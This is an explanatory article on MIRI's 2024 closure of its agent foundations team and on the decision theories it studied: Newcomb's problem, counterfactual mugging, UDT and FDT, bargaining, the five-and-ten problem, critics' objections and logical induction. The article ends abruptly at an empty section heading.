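# MIRI's 2024 closure of its agent foundations team and what became of its decision theory and bargaining research

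## The institute and the problems its theorists studied

At the end of June 2024, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, parted ways with its agent foundations team, a small group of mathematicians who worked on the theory of rational agents. MIRI announced in its newsletter that Scott Garrabrant and the others would continue as independent researchers. It was unclear how much of the work would continue outside MIRI, where it had been done for about a decade.

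MIRI had changed course several times before. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. He assumed then that greater intelligence brings greater morality. He soon decided that this was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to making such systems pursue what people want, which the field now calls alignment. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities of people concerned with existential risk and clear thinking. In 2013 it took its present name and made mathematical research its main business. By July 2016 it planned to split its time about evenly between that research and a new agenda on machine-learning systems (MIRI's blog post *New paper*, 2016). Its main effort from 2017 to 2020 was an engineering-heavy programme, and in January 2024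 it put policy and public communication first.

### Agent foundations

Agent foundations is mathematical research on what it means for an agent to reason, decide and trust itself when it is part of the world it reasons about. MIRI published its agenda for this research under another title in December 2014 and gave it the agent foundations name in July 2016 to distinguish it from the machine-learning agenda, according to an update to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014).

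Most of the difficulty comes from the agent being part of the world. In the classic mathematical model of learning, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, an agent receives a stream of bits from an environment and predicts the next one, but the two are otherwise separate. A real machine runs on hardware inside its environment, can alter that hardware, and has to include itself in its model of the world.

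In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argued that building safe AI requires such a theory because testing cannot be enough for a system that may act in situations its builders never imagined. They cited an evolutionary search program meant to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. The program turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant would never have revealed that solution. Builders therefore need to understand exactly what problem a system should solve, and why this particular system can be expected to solve it. They cannot study why a particular system would work until it exists, but Soares and Fallenstein thought that work on the problem could start at once.

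MIRI's theorists took computer chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves and works backwards from the end. The tree is far too large for anyone to build that player, but without the idea of the tree it is hard to justify trusting any practical shortcut. MIRI wanted an equivalent of Shannon's tree for intelligence in general. In its agenda, it conceded that practice has often come before theory, and claimed only that the order matters where mistakes kill people. The history of computer chess is better evidence that such a theory would be useful than that it was urgent, because it doesn't show how long the theory would take or whether it would be ready before generally intelligent machines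 were built.

Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that few others worked on and that nobody could safely hand over to an AI system. Four of them concerned reliable reasoning and action:

- *Realistic world-models:* how an agent should learn about a world that contains it.
- *Decision theory:* what makes one of its available actions the best.
- *Logical uncertainty:* how to assign probabilities to facts that follow from what the agent knows but that it has not yet computed. Someone may have the full plan of an elaborate ball-dropping machine and still not know which chute the ball will come out of.
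- *Vingean reflection,* after the writer Vernor Vinge: how an agent can trust a successor smarter than itself, whose moves it cannot work out in advance. Gödel's theorems get in the way here, because an agent that relies on formal proof cannot prove its own reasoning consistent, and so cannot vouch for a successor that reasons the same way.

Garrabrant worked mainly on logical uncertainty, according to MIRI's *Our Team* page, while Sam Eisenstat and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen combined it with decision theory. Abram Demski looked for gaps in the existing formal theories of rationality.

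### Newcomb's problem

A decision theory is a rule for choosing the best available act. The two standard theories both weigh the value of each possible outcome by its probability, but they disagree about which probability to use. Evidential decision theory (EDT) treats the act as evidence and uses the probability of each outcome given that evidence, while causal decision theory (CDT) considers only what the act would cause. The two theories recommend the same act in most everyday situations.

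It makes a large difference in a case that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which she has been right 99% of the time.

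An agent following EDT calculates:

- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

and takes one box. An agent following CDT points out that the money is already in place. Let *p* be the probability that the opaque box is full, a probability that nothing the agent does now can change. One box is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and both boxes are worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever *p* is. So this agent takes both, and usually walks away with $1,000. The predictor need not be anywhere near perfect for the theories to split. With these sums EDT favours one box as soon as her accuracy passes 50.05%.

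The usual argument for taking one box is that people who do so end up richer. Defenders of CDT reply that the game rewards irrationality. They can grant that a rational person would, before the prediction, cultivate a disposition to take one box, and still hold that taking both is the rational act once the boxes are filled, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains. Yudkowsky and Soares object that the predictor pays people for the act she predicts, which anyone can choose, however they reach their decision. She would be unfair if she paid only people who decided in a particular way, such as by picking whichever option comes first alphabetically.

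EDT also seems to go wrong in a case where smoking does not cause cancer, but a hidden lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. An agent following EDT gives up a harmless pleasure because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. An agent following CDT smokes, which most people think is right. Neither theory gives the answer that leaves the agent better off in both cases.

A program that can edit its own code can literally follow the advice to cultivate a disposition, which is of limited use to a person. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) treat self-modification as a test of rationality, in which a decision theory is in some sense inconsistent if it recommends replacing itself with another. CDT fails this test in Newcomb's problem. They also see a safety problem, because a proof that an AI system has some desirable property is worth little if the system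 has reason to change that property later.

### Counterfactual mugging

EDT gets the million in Newcomb's problem, but both theories fail in another thought experiment, which Nesov (2009) introduced in *Counterfactual Mugging*. In a version with smaller sums from Demski and colleagues, Omega, a being that predicts people perfectly, flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays you $100, but only if you would have handed over the $10 on heads. You know all these rules and trust Omega completely.

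The coin has landed heads, and Omega asks the agent to pay. Paying gains the agent nothing, because the $100 was available only if the coin landed tails. Under CDT, the agent should refuse because paying only causes a loss. EDT also recommends refusing, because once the agent has seen heads, its payment is no evidence that it will receive the $100.

Policies can be compared from the standpoint before the flip. A policy specifies which action to take after each possible observation.

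- pay if asked: 0.5 × (−$10) + 0.5 × $100 = $45
- refuse if asked: $0

Anyone choosing in advance would agree to pay and would sign a contract to guarantee it. Nesov ruled out such commitments by having Omega reveal the game only after the coin toss. In his version the payment was $100 and the prize $10,000, so the policy of paying was worth $4,950 on average.

This problem arises from what the agent learns before choosing, whereas Newcomb's problem arises from the difference between causes and evidence. Both theories are updateful, meaning that an agent following them revises its probabilities based on what it has seen before it chooses. After that revision, the branch with the $100 has probability zero. An agent that judged its policy by its prior, the probabilities it held before observing anything, would pay. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) is based on this idea, and Yudkowsky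 and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT) belongs to the same family.

Readers of Nesov's post objected almost at once that there might also be a being called No-mega, which gives $100 to people who would have refused Omega, and asked why anyone should prepare for one and not the other. The answer depends on how likely each of them is. If the probability of meeting No-mega is *p* and that of meeting Omega is 1 − *p*, the policy of paying is worth (1 − *p*) × $45 and the policy of refusing is worth *p* × $100. Paying is better as long as *p* is below 9/29, or about 31%. This answers the objection as stated, but it makes the right act depend heavily on the prior, and the thought experiment doesn't show where a good prior comes from.

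### Three tools for bargaining

The same gap between a good policy and a good act appears in bargaining. The simplest example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each can swerve or hold firm. The payoffs in the table are made up, and each cell lists driver A's payoff first.

| | B swerves | B holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 5, 5 | 2, 8 |
| **A holds firm** | 8, 2 | 0, 0 |

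Each driver does best to hold firm if the other will swerve, and to swerve and settle for 2 if the other will hold firm. This gives two stable outcomes, and the drivers disagree about which is better. In a third stable outcome, each holds firm at random with probability 0.6. They then crash 36% of the time and average 3.2 each, which is less than each would get if both swerved. A driver who can visibly throw away the steering wheel gets 8, provided the other has not just done the same.

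In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or rejects. Rejection leaves both with nothing. A responder who thinks only about what happens next accepts $1, since $1 is more than nothing, and a proposer who knows this keeps $9. If the proposer knows the responder will reject anything under $5, the responder gets $5. But if a proposer offers $1 anyway, rejecting it costs the responder $1 and gains nothing. As in the mugging, the policy benefits the agent only if the agent would follow it even when doing so hurts. Demski and colleagues make the same point about nuclear deterrence. Agents following CDT or EDT cannot credibly promise to retaliate, because once the attack has come, retaliating would only leave them worse off.

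Neither game settles what a fair agreement would be. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) derived an answer from four conditions. The agreement should leave no alternative that both parties prefer. If their positions are symmetrical, they should gain equally. Removing options they would not have chosen should not change the result. Because each person's scale of utility is arbitrary, the answer cannot depend on the units. The only rule that meets these conditions is to choose the agreement that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over what each gets if talks fail. Economists call that fallback the disagreement point and the rule the Nash bargaining solution.

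If two people who value each dollar equally are dividing $10, and both get nothing if they fail to agree, the disagreement point is (0, 0). The Nash bargaining solution maximizes *x* × (10 − *x*), where *x* is the first person's share, so each person gets $5. If the first person has an outside offer of $2, the disagreement point becomes (2, 0) and the product becomes (*x* − 2) × (10 − *x*), which is largest at *x* = 6. The first person then gets $6 and the second gets $4, so each gains $4 over what they would get without a deal.

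Each extra dollar in one person's fallback therefore adds 50 cents to that person's share of the agreement. Unfortunately, so does each dollar taken off the other person's fallback. If the first person has no outside offer but can credibly threaten to make the second $2 worse off if talks fail, the disagreement point is (0, −2) and the split is again 6/4. In this paper Nash excluded such threats by assuming that neither party can affect the other's welfare without consent. He also assumed equal bargaining skill and full knowledge of each other's tastes. His solution determines the division for a given disagreement point, but not what happens when the parties try to shift that point in their favor.

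### When agents can read each other

These cases are less far-fetched for software, because a program can run as many copies and one program can read another's code. Yudkowsky and Soares describe two people who reason identically and play a prisoner's dilemma in separate rooms. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. The payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with the twin in the predictor's place. Agents following CDT both defect and get $1,000 each.

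Soares and Fallenstein found a deeper difficulty. To choose, an agent has to consider what would happen if it acted otherwise. But a deterministic program will take exactly one action, so every alternative describes the program producing an output that it does not produce. In that impossible case, an exact copy would presumably do the same thing as the agent. It is less clear what another program would do if it ran the same algorithm in a different language, or matched the agent only 98% of the time. Soares and Fallenstein had no satisfactory theory of such "logical counterfactuals", and without one, "best available action" has no exact meaning for an agent surrounded by copies and predictors.

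In bargaining, a policy works as a commitment when the other player can read it, so players compete through their choice of policies before anyone makes an offer. Suppose B reads A's program before a game of Chicken and finds that it holds firm whatever B does. B's best reply is to swerve, which gives A 8 and B 2, so B does worse for having read the program and responded sensibly. If both programs hold firm regardless, both players get 0. Likewise, a responder in the ultimatum game that visibly rejects anything under $5 gets $5, and one that visibly rejects anything under $9 may get $9, unless the proposer's program is just as visibly committed to offering less.

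Mutual prediction can also run forever, because if A decides by simulating B while B simulates A, neither simulation ends. Programs can avoid this by looking for proofs about each other instead of running each other. Soares and Fallenstein cited a 2014 result by Mihály Bárász and colleagues, who built agents that read each other's source code and act on what they can prove from it. Some of these agents cooperate reliably in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and cannot be exploited. However, the prisoner's dilemma has one joint outcome that both players can readily agree to aim for, while Chicken and the division of $10 have many, and each side prefers a different one.

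## Timeless, updateless and functional decision theory, 2009 to 2017

An agent following CDT does badly against predictors and copies of itself, and neither CDT nor EDT tells an agent to pay in counterfactual mugging. Three theories were attempts to fix these failures. They share the idea that an agent chooses the output of a computation that may also be running elsewhere, in a copy or in a predictor's model of the agent. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT) handles predictors and copies. UDT, which the computer engineer Wei Dai published in 2009, also handles the mugging. FDT, from 2017, puts the shared idea into terms that academic philosophers use.

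### From timeless to updateless decision theory

Yudkowsky sketched timeless decision theory (TDT) in August 2009 on LessWrong, the discussion site he had started that February. The Singularity Institute published his full account in 2010. An agent following TDT chooses as if it were setting the result of an abstract computation, which also determines what every copy and accurate simulation of the agent does. It therefore takes only one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperates with a copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma.

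EDT already gave those answers, but an agent following it also gives up smoking in the lesion case. In 1978 the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued that nobody can consistently take one box and smoke, because the two problems have the same structure. In both, something the act cannot affect determines whether the agent gets the large prize, and the act only adds or forgoes a small one. Yudkowsky responded by imagining an agent following CDT that is offered two binding contracts, an argument he and Soares repeat. One contract commits the agent to take one box and takes effect before the prediction. The other commits it not to smoke and takes effect before the cancer spreads. The agent signs the first, which makes the predictor fill the box, and turns down the second, which does nothing for its health. So the cases differ even by the standards of CDT, because the predictor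 works from a model of the agent's reasoning and the lesion does not.

An agent following TDT still revises its probabilities before it chooses, so it refuses Omega once the coin has landed heads. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) removed that step. It describes the agent as a program S that receives an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output Y. The world is another program, which calls S as a subroutine, perhaps in several places. Returning Y on input X changes what happens wherever the world calls S with X, and wherever it calls another program that always gives the same output as S.

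Dai's agent has a list of world-programs that it cares about and a utility function over how they run. When it receives an input X, it estimates how all of them would run for each possible output, and returns the output with the highest expected utility. It keeps every world-program on the list, even if X rules out that world.

Dai wrote counterfactual mugging as a short world-program, using Nesov's dollar amounts. If the coin lands heads, the program calls S and subtracts $100 if S agrees to pay. If the coin lands tails, it calls Omega's prediction of what S does on heads and adds $10,000 if Omega predicts that S pays. An agent that has seen heads still gives each branch a weight of one half. Paying costs it $50 on average and gains it $5,000 times the increase in the chance that Omega predicts payment. The agent should therefore pay if that increase is more than one percentage point, which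 can be true even if Omega is a very poor predictor.

An updateless agent still uses what it observes. In another of Dai's examples, an agent watches someone draw balls from an urn of five red and five white balls, and states the probability of red before each draw. It gets the best average score by answering with the number of red balls left divided by the total number left, which is also the answer ordinary updating gives. UDT and the standard theories give different answers only when something in one branch depends on what the agent would do in another.

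### One action at a time, or the whole policy

In 2010, Dai corrected a flaw in his first version, UDT 1.0, with UDT 1.1. In a slightly simplified form of the notation used by Demski and colleagues, π is the agent's policy, *o* an observation, *a* an action and *u* the agent's utility. E is the expected value according to the prior, and "argmax" means the option that makes the expression after it largest.

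- UDT 1.0: π(*o*) = argmax over actions *a* of E[*u* | π(*o*) = *a*]
- UDT 1.1: π = argmax over policies *f* of E[*u* | π = *f*]

An agent following UDT 1.0 chooses the best response to the observation it has just made, treating its responses to other observations as unknown. Under UDT 1.1, the agent instead compares complete policies, picks the best, and takes the action that policy prescribes for its observation.

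Demski and colleagues show the difference with two buttons. An experimenter asks an agent to press red or green, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is now the second time and asks again. Pressing green both times pays $10, pressing red both times pays $5, and a mismatch pays nothing. The agent knows these rules throughout. Let *q* be the probability, according to its prior, that its other instance presses red, and suppose that its own press is no evidence about the other one. Under UDT 1.0 the two actions are worth:

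- green: (1 − *q*) × $10
- red: *q* × $5

Red is better when 5*q* is more than 10 − 10*q*, or when *q* is above 2/3. If *q* is 0.9, red is worth $4.50 and green only $1. The other instance reasons the same way, so both press red and the agent collects $5, which confirms its pessimism about itself. An agent following UDT 1.1 compares four policies, worth $10, $5, $0 and $0, and presses green twice. An agent following UDT 1.0 would also have pressed green if the two occasions had looked identical, because a single choice would then have determined both presses.

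Assuming that the instances are correlated doesn't always help. In Dai's example, two copies of an agent, numbered 1 and 2, each choose A or B, and each wins $10 only if their choices differ. If copy 1 assumes that copy 2 will match it, both options look worthless. If it assumes that copy 2 will do the opposite, both options look equally good, so it may choose A. Copy 2 may choose A for the same reason, and then neither wins. Under UDT 1.1, both copies settle on the same policy, such as "1 chooses A, 2 chooses B", and win.

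That repair relies on the copies sharing the same code and preferences. Dai was pessimistic about agents that share neither. He had hoped that a fair outcome would emerge if each agent pursued its own preferences while accounting for these correlations. Since that was not enough even for copies of one agent, he suspected that someone would first have to specify a fair way to merge preferences, and then work out how to get agents to join.

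UDT 1.1 also requires far too much computation to be practical. An agent that sees one of two signals at each of ten steps, and chooses between two actions each time, could have seen any of 2,046 histories when it acts. It has 2 to the power of 2,046 policies to compare, a number with 616 digits. UDT 1.0 avoids that search but not the coordination failures.

### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their 2017 paper for readers who knew CDT and EDT. They put all three theories in the same form, so that the only difference is in how an agent imagines the result of each option. In each case the agent picks the action *a* with the highest expected value V, where *x* is what it has observed:

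- EDT: E[V | Act = *a*, Obs = *x*]
- CDT: E[V | do(Act = *a*), Obs = *x*]
- FDT: E[V | do(FDT(P, G, *x*) = *a*)]

The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. The agent has a graph with arrows showing what depends on what. To evaluate do(Act = *a*), it sets the act to *a*, recalculates everything that depends on the act, directly or indirectly, and leaves the rest unchanged. In FDT the agent instead does this to the output of its own decision function, given its probabilities P, its graph G and its observation *x*.

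The arrows from that variable represent what Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function. Working calculators in Paris and Tokyo both display 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. If both happen to be pink, their colours are not subjunctively dependent, because buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo. Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, someone in Paris who writes down the number on the calculator would have written a different number if the calculator had displayed one.

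In Newcomb's problem, the graph for CDT has no arrow from the act to the contents of the opaque box, so the agent holds the contents fixed and takes both boxes. The graph for FDT has arrows from the decision function to both the act and the prediction. The opaque box is full with probability 0.99 if the agent sets the function's output to "one box", and 0.01 if it sets the output to "both boxes". The rest of the calculation is the same as in EDT, and the agent takes one box. But in the smoking case no arrow runs from the function to the lesion, so an agent following FDT smokes.

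FDT gives a different answer from CDT and EDT in a blackmail case that Soares and Fallenstein devised for *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015). A blackmailer has information that would cost both her and the agent $1,000,000 if it came out. She can start a program that will publish it unless the agent sends her $1,000 within a day, and she cannot stop the program herself once it is running. She starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. An agent following CDT or EDT that receives her demand will pay, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. She predicts this, so she blackmails such agents.

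On receiving the letter, an agent following FDT considers what would follow from each possible output of its decision function. If the output is "pay", the blackmailer predicts this and the agent loses $1,000. If it is "refuse", she usually predicts that too and never starts the program. If she wrongly expects a refuser to pay 0.09% of the time, refusing costs $900 on average, so the agent refuses, even though it has received the letter and knows that this is one of her mistakes. At an error rate of 0.11%, refusing would cost $1,100 on average, so the agent would pay. FDT therefore doesn't reject all threats, since the agent gives in to this one when the error rate is above 0.1%.

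The same paper describes a case in which only EDT goes wrong. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor sends her a letter only if exactly one of two things is true: the house has no termites and she will pay $1,000 on reading the letter, or the house has termites and she will not pay. Under EDT she pays, because payment would be evidence that the house has no termites. Under CDT and FDT she refuses. If one house in a hundred has termites, a policy of paying costs her $990 on average and does nothing to prevent termites.

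FDT and UDT usually agree on what to do, but they differ in how the agent works out what its choice would change. In Demski and colleagues' formulation of UDT, the agent conditions on a statement about its own policy, much as an EDT agent conditions on an act, but it uses its prior probabilities without updating them on what it observes. An FDT agent alters a graph, as a CDT agent does, and its observations change which output it alters. When it receives the blackmail letter, it considers its function's output for the input "letter" and still takes into account the worlds where no letter came. The formula in the 2017 paper selects single actions, like UDT 1.0. Yudkowsky and Soares preferred a version that selects whole policies, but they left it out for simplicity because they thought the difference mattered only in dilemmas with several agents, which are the dilemmas a theory of bargaining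 has to address.

### The five-and-ten problem

FDT's graph has to show what would change if the function had a different output, which is as impossible as 6288 + 1048 having a different sum. Soares and Fallenstein had left this problem of logical counterfactuals unsolved. Pearl showed how to work out causal arrows from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares had no such method for the non-causal arrows and called this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. UDT has the same gap. Dai left these counterfactuals to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that he did not specify, and E[*u* | π = *f*] has no clear meaning for an agent that has already worked out that its policy is not *f*.

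The five-and-ten problem shows how badly this can go. A program can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it reasons by formal proof about a world that contains it. It searches for a proof of the statement "if I take the five I get $5, and if I take the ten I get $0". If it finds one, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. The statement looks false, so the search should fail. It succeeds, for the following reason:

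1. Suppose that the statement has a proof. The program finds it and takes the five.
2. The program then gets $5, which makes the first half of the statement true.
3. It does not take the ten. In logic, an "if" sentence whose condition is false counts as true, so the second half is true as well.
4. The program's formal system can carry out steps 1 to 3, and so it can prove that if the statement has a proof, the statement is true.
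5. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, any system of this kind that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself.

So, given enough time to search, the program finds the proof and takes the five. It has not proved anything false, because its logic counts an "if" statement as true whenever the condition is false. Since the program never takes the ten, "if I take the ten I get $0" is true. The program needed a sense of "if" in which taking the ten would have paid $10.

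Probabilities don't remove the difficulty. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent following EDT that can take $1 or $100 and is certain that it will take the $1. It cannot condition on taking the $100, because it gives that event a probability of zero. They then add a tiny chance that a cosmic ray flips its choice, in which case it will need a $1,000 check-up. If the agent expects to take the $1, it takes the $100 only when a ray has struck, so taking the $100 looks like a net loss of $900. It therefore takes the $1, as it expected. An agent with a correct causal or functional graph, which someone has to supply, ignores that correlation and takes the $100.

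Yudkowsky and Soares considered avoiding the problem by having the agent ask what would happen if it used a different decision function, which is possible. They found that the problem returns, because the predictor in Newcomb's problem has modelled the function the agent really uses, and the agent still has to imagine that function behaving differently. They thought the difficulty was technical rather than philosophical, since people can reason about how others would have predicted them had they acted otherwise. That is a reason to expect workable rules of thumb, but it doesn't provide a definition.

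### What reached the philosophy journals

Philosophers had been working on related ideas independently of MIRI. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2009) argued against a defence of standard decision theory which holds that a rule is not at fault if it leads to disaster only for agents who cannot bind themselves in advance. *Philosophical Studies* published the paper in 2010. In 2012 Wolfgang Spohn argued in *Synthese* that causal decision theorists should take one box.

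The main FDT paper did not get into a journal at that stage. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed it for one and later published his comments in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He wrote that he had recommended major revisions, but that the editors, who had already seen one round of these, rejected the paper. He thought it made a significant point but was unclear, treated its rivals superficially and overlooked close predecessors, including the theory in David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement*. He denied that working outside academia had counted against the authors, and noted that highly ranked philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions.

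A shorter case for FDT, "Cheating Death in Damascus" by the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein and Soares, did appear in *The Journal of Philosophy* in 2020. They offered new counterexamples to CDT and EDT and presented FDT as the theory that solves both sets. They granted that a full version of FDT would need a theory of logical counterfactuals and of when two algorithms are similar.

The title refers to an old story that Gibbard and Harper turned into a problem for CDT. Death, who predicts perfectly, tells a man in Damascus that he will come for the man tomorrow. The man can stay or flee to Aleppo, but Death will be waiting in whichever city he chooses. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, fleeing costs $1,000 and survival is worth $1,000,000. An agent following FDT stays and saves the $1,000. An agent following CDT treats Death's location as independent of its choice, so it wants to flee whenever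 it expects to stay, and vice versa. Under one proposal for resolving this instability, the agent ends up 50.05% confident that it will stay and values both options at $499,500.

Now someone offers the CDT agent, for $1, a truly random coin that Death cannot predict. The agent calculates that using the coin is also worth $499,500, no more than choosing without it, so it declines to buy the coin. It turns down a 50% chance of survival even though it knows that it will otherwise die. This is the most damaging case against CDT in the 2017 paper, because the agent acts against its own beliefs. Schwarz replied that most causal decision theorists would not accept that their theory gets such cases wrong.

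### Objections and replies

Schwarz's technical objection was to FDT's use of impossible suppositions. Mathematicians also suppose impossible things in proofs by contradiction, but they accept everything that follows, and every statement follows from a mathematical falsehood. By that standard, if FDT had recommended taking both boxes, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars. He added that probabilities that allow for mathematical falsehoods no longer obey the usual laws, which undermines Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that an established theorem justifying CDT also covers FDT. Defenders can point to logical induction, MIRI's 2016 method of assigning probabilities to unproved statements. It partly answers the worry about probabilities, but leaves open what to suppose about a statement that the agent already knows is false.

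In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill called FDT a promissory note, because nobody can tell what it recommends without an account of subjunctive dependence. He asked readers to imagine a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly where ours does not. The two calculators run different algorithms if the sign means the same thing in both places, but the same algorithm if it means the opposite abroad. He held that no further fact settles the matter, and so no fact settles whether a predictor is running the agent's algorithm. A defender can reply that anyone who thinks minds are computations also needs facts about which computation a physical system performs, but this reply doesn't supply those facts.

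Many predictors do not model anyone's reasoning. MacAskill imagined one who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. Nationality works like the smoking lesion, so an agent following FDT takes both boxes. Demski, who had read a draft, suggested that Yudkowsky and Soares could accept this. MacAskill thought doing so would remove much of the theory's motivation, since the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor works. But Demski's reply is consistent with the rest of FDT, and an agent that already knows it is Scottish cannot change what this predictor will expect.

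MacAskill also objected that, as a physical process gradually becomes more like a predictor, FDT's advice must flip at some arbitrary point. But every theory that picks the best option changes its advice when one option's value overtakes another's. This answers the objection if subjunctive dependence comes in degrees, and Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that an imperfect model weakens the dependence without destroying it.

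The objections that most readers remember concern FDT's recommendations for an agent that already knows its situation. Schwarz imagined a case in which a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer would save you from ruin, and you would never be in such a position again. Under FDT, you should refuse, because people who refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz objected that you are already being blackmailed, so it is too late to avoid it.

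In MacAskill's more extreme example, you must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Left contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take that box. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times simulated you and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that you would take Right. She wrote in a note that she had predicted Right. She is long dead, and you are alone in the universe. According to MacAskill, FDT requires you to take Left. He concluded that FDT violates a principle that any decision theory should satisfy, which is to choose the act with the best outcome when you are certain what each act will bring.

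Demski replied, in the comments on MacAskill's post, that a decision problem should include how agents come to face it, and that we should judge a policy by its results across that whole process. Always taking Right costs $100, while always taking Left is free but leads one agent in a trillion trillion to burn to death. On this view, the person looking at the bomb is like someone who accepted very good odds and lost. Judged by the prior probabilities, Left is better for anyone who values their life at less than $100 trillion trillion.

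Another commenter pointed out that the story does not specify whether the simulated agent saw a bomb in the Left box. If the simulated agent saw an empty box, an agent that sees a bomb knows that the predictor has made her rare mistake, and it can take Right without affecting the prediction. UDT then also recommends Right. The dispute remains only if the simulated agent saw a bomb too, and it is then about whether an agent should still care about branches that it knows it is not in. Schwarz admitted of his own example that neither side could prove its verdict from neutral premises.

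Yudkowsky and Soares hoped to settle such disagreements by comparing results, since agents following FDT end up with more. Schwarz replied that people who follow FDT do better among all those a blackmailer might target, but people who follow CDT do better among those who have already received a blackmail letter. Yudkowsky and Soares limited their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the dilemma at hand, but they could not define this class exactly. A causal decision theorist can say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box.

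Schwarz also built a case in which FDT seems to do badly by any measure. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, he would probably not exist, and he values even a miserable existence. So under FDT he has children and is miserable. A reader of Schwarz's post answered that following FDT does make each such man more likely to exist, which is what he wants most. That answer works only if the average includes people who were never born, since among those who exist, the followers of CDT are happier.

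Schwarz thought that designers could get most of FDT's benefits more easily by changing what an agent wants. A CDT agent that would rather ruin a blackmailer than pay is a poor target for blackmail, and one that cares about its twin cooperates with it. These agents would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thought such situations practically never arise. Yudkowsky and Soares expected them to become common among AI systems, and they wanted one rule that would not require giving an agent new preferences for each dilemma.

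MacAskill's alternative was to keep CDT and apply it separately to acts and to characters. Defecting can be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma even if it is right to be the sort of person who cooperates. This extends the usual defence of taking both boxes and has the same difficulty with programs that can rewrite themselves.

Demski gave the clearest answer to what "doing better" means. He explained that FDT was an umbrella term for theories of MIRI's kind and was partly vague by design. UDT, he said, has a definite standard, which is that the best policy is the one with the highest expected value according to the agent's own prior. MacAskill had objected that by this standard, someone who once expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but has since found that they prefer hummus should still order avocado. Demski pointed out that the policy "order whichever I turn out to like" scores higher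 by the prior than "always order avocado". He considered the standard fully adequate for single-player games, but conceded that it did not yet cover multiplayer games or uncertainty about logic.

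## Logical time, commitment races and bargaining, 2016 to early 2024

In 2016 MIRI's theorists made progress on uncertainty about logic, one of the two gaps that Demski acknowledged in UDT's standard. That work led them to the other gap, games with several players. A program's behavior is a mathematical fact, so an agent that can estimate mathematical facts can also estimate the moves of an opposing program. How long the agent thinks before settling on a policy then affects how well it bargains.

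### Logical induction

In 2016 Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI published logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It works like a betting market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so the price of a share serves as the statement's probability. The algorithm runs in rounds:

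1. A theorem prover adds more statements to a growing list of proved ones.
2. A new trader joins the market. Traders are programs with limited budgets, and each decides what it would buy and sell at any given prices.
3. The algorithm finds prices at which the traders as a group could make almost no profit, however the open statements turn out. Such prices always exist if a small change in price never makes a trader's orders jump.

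Every trading program that runs reasonably fast eventually joins the market. Suppose the market keeps pricing shares in statements such as "the trillionth digit of pi is 7" at 30 cents, for one distant digit after another. A trader can sell a share in each statement for 30 cents and pay out $1 about one time in ten, making 20 cents a share on average. As its wealth grows, its sales push the price down towards 10 cents. The market therefore reaches a sensible probability long before the theorem prover determines the digit.

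Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that no reasonably fast trader can make unlimited profits from this market while risking only a limited amount. Many other good properties follow, such as that the probabilities settle down over time and come to respect the logical relations between statements. But these guarantees apply in the long run and don't limit how wrong the market can be in any particular early round. The algorithm is also much too slow for practical use.

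### Choosing a policy before doing the mathematics

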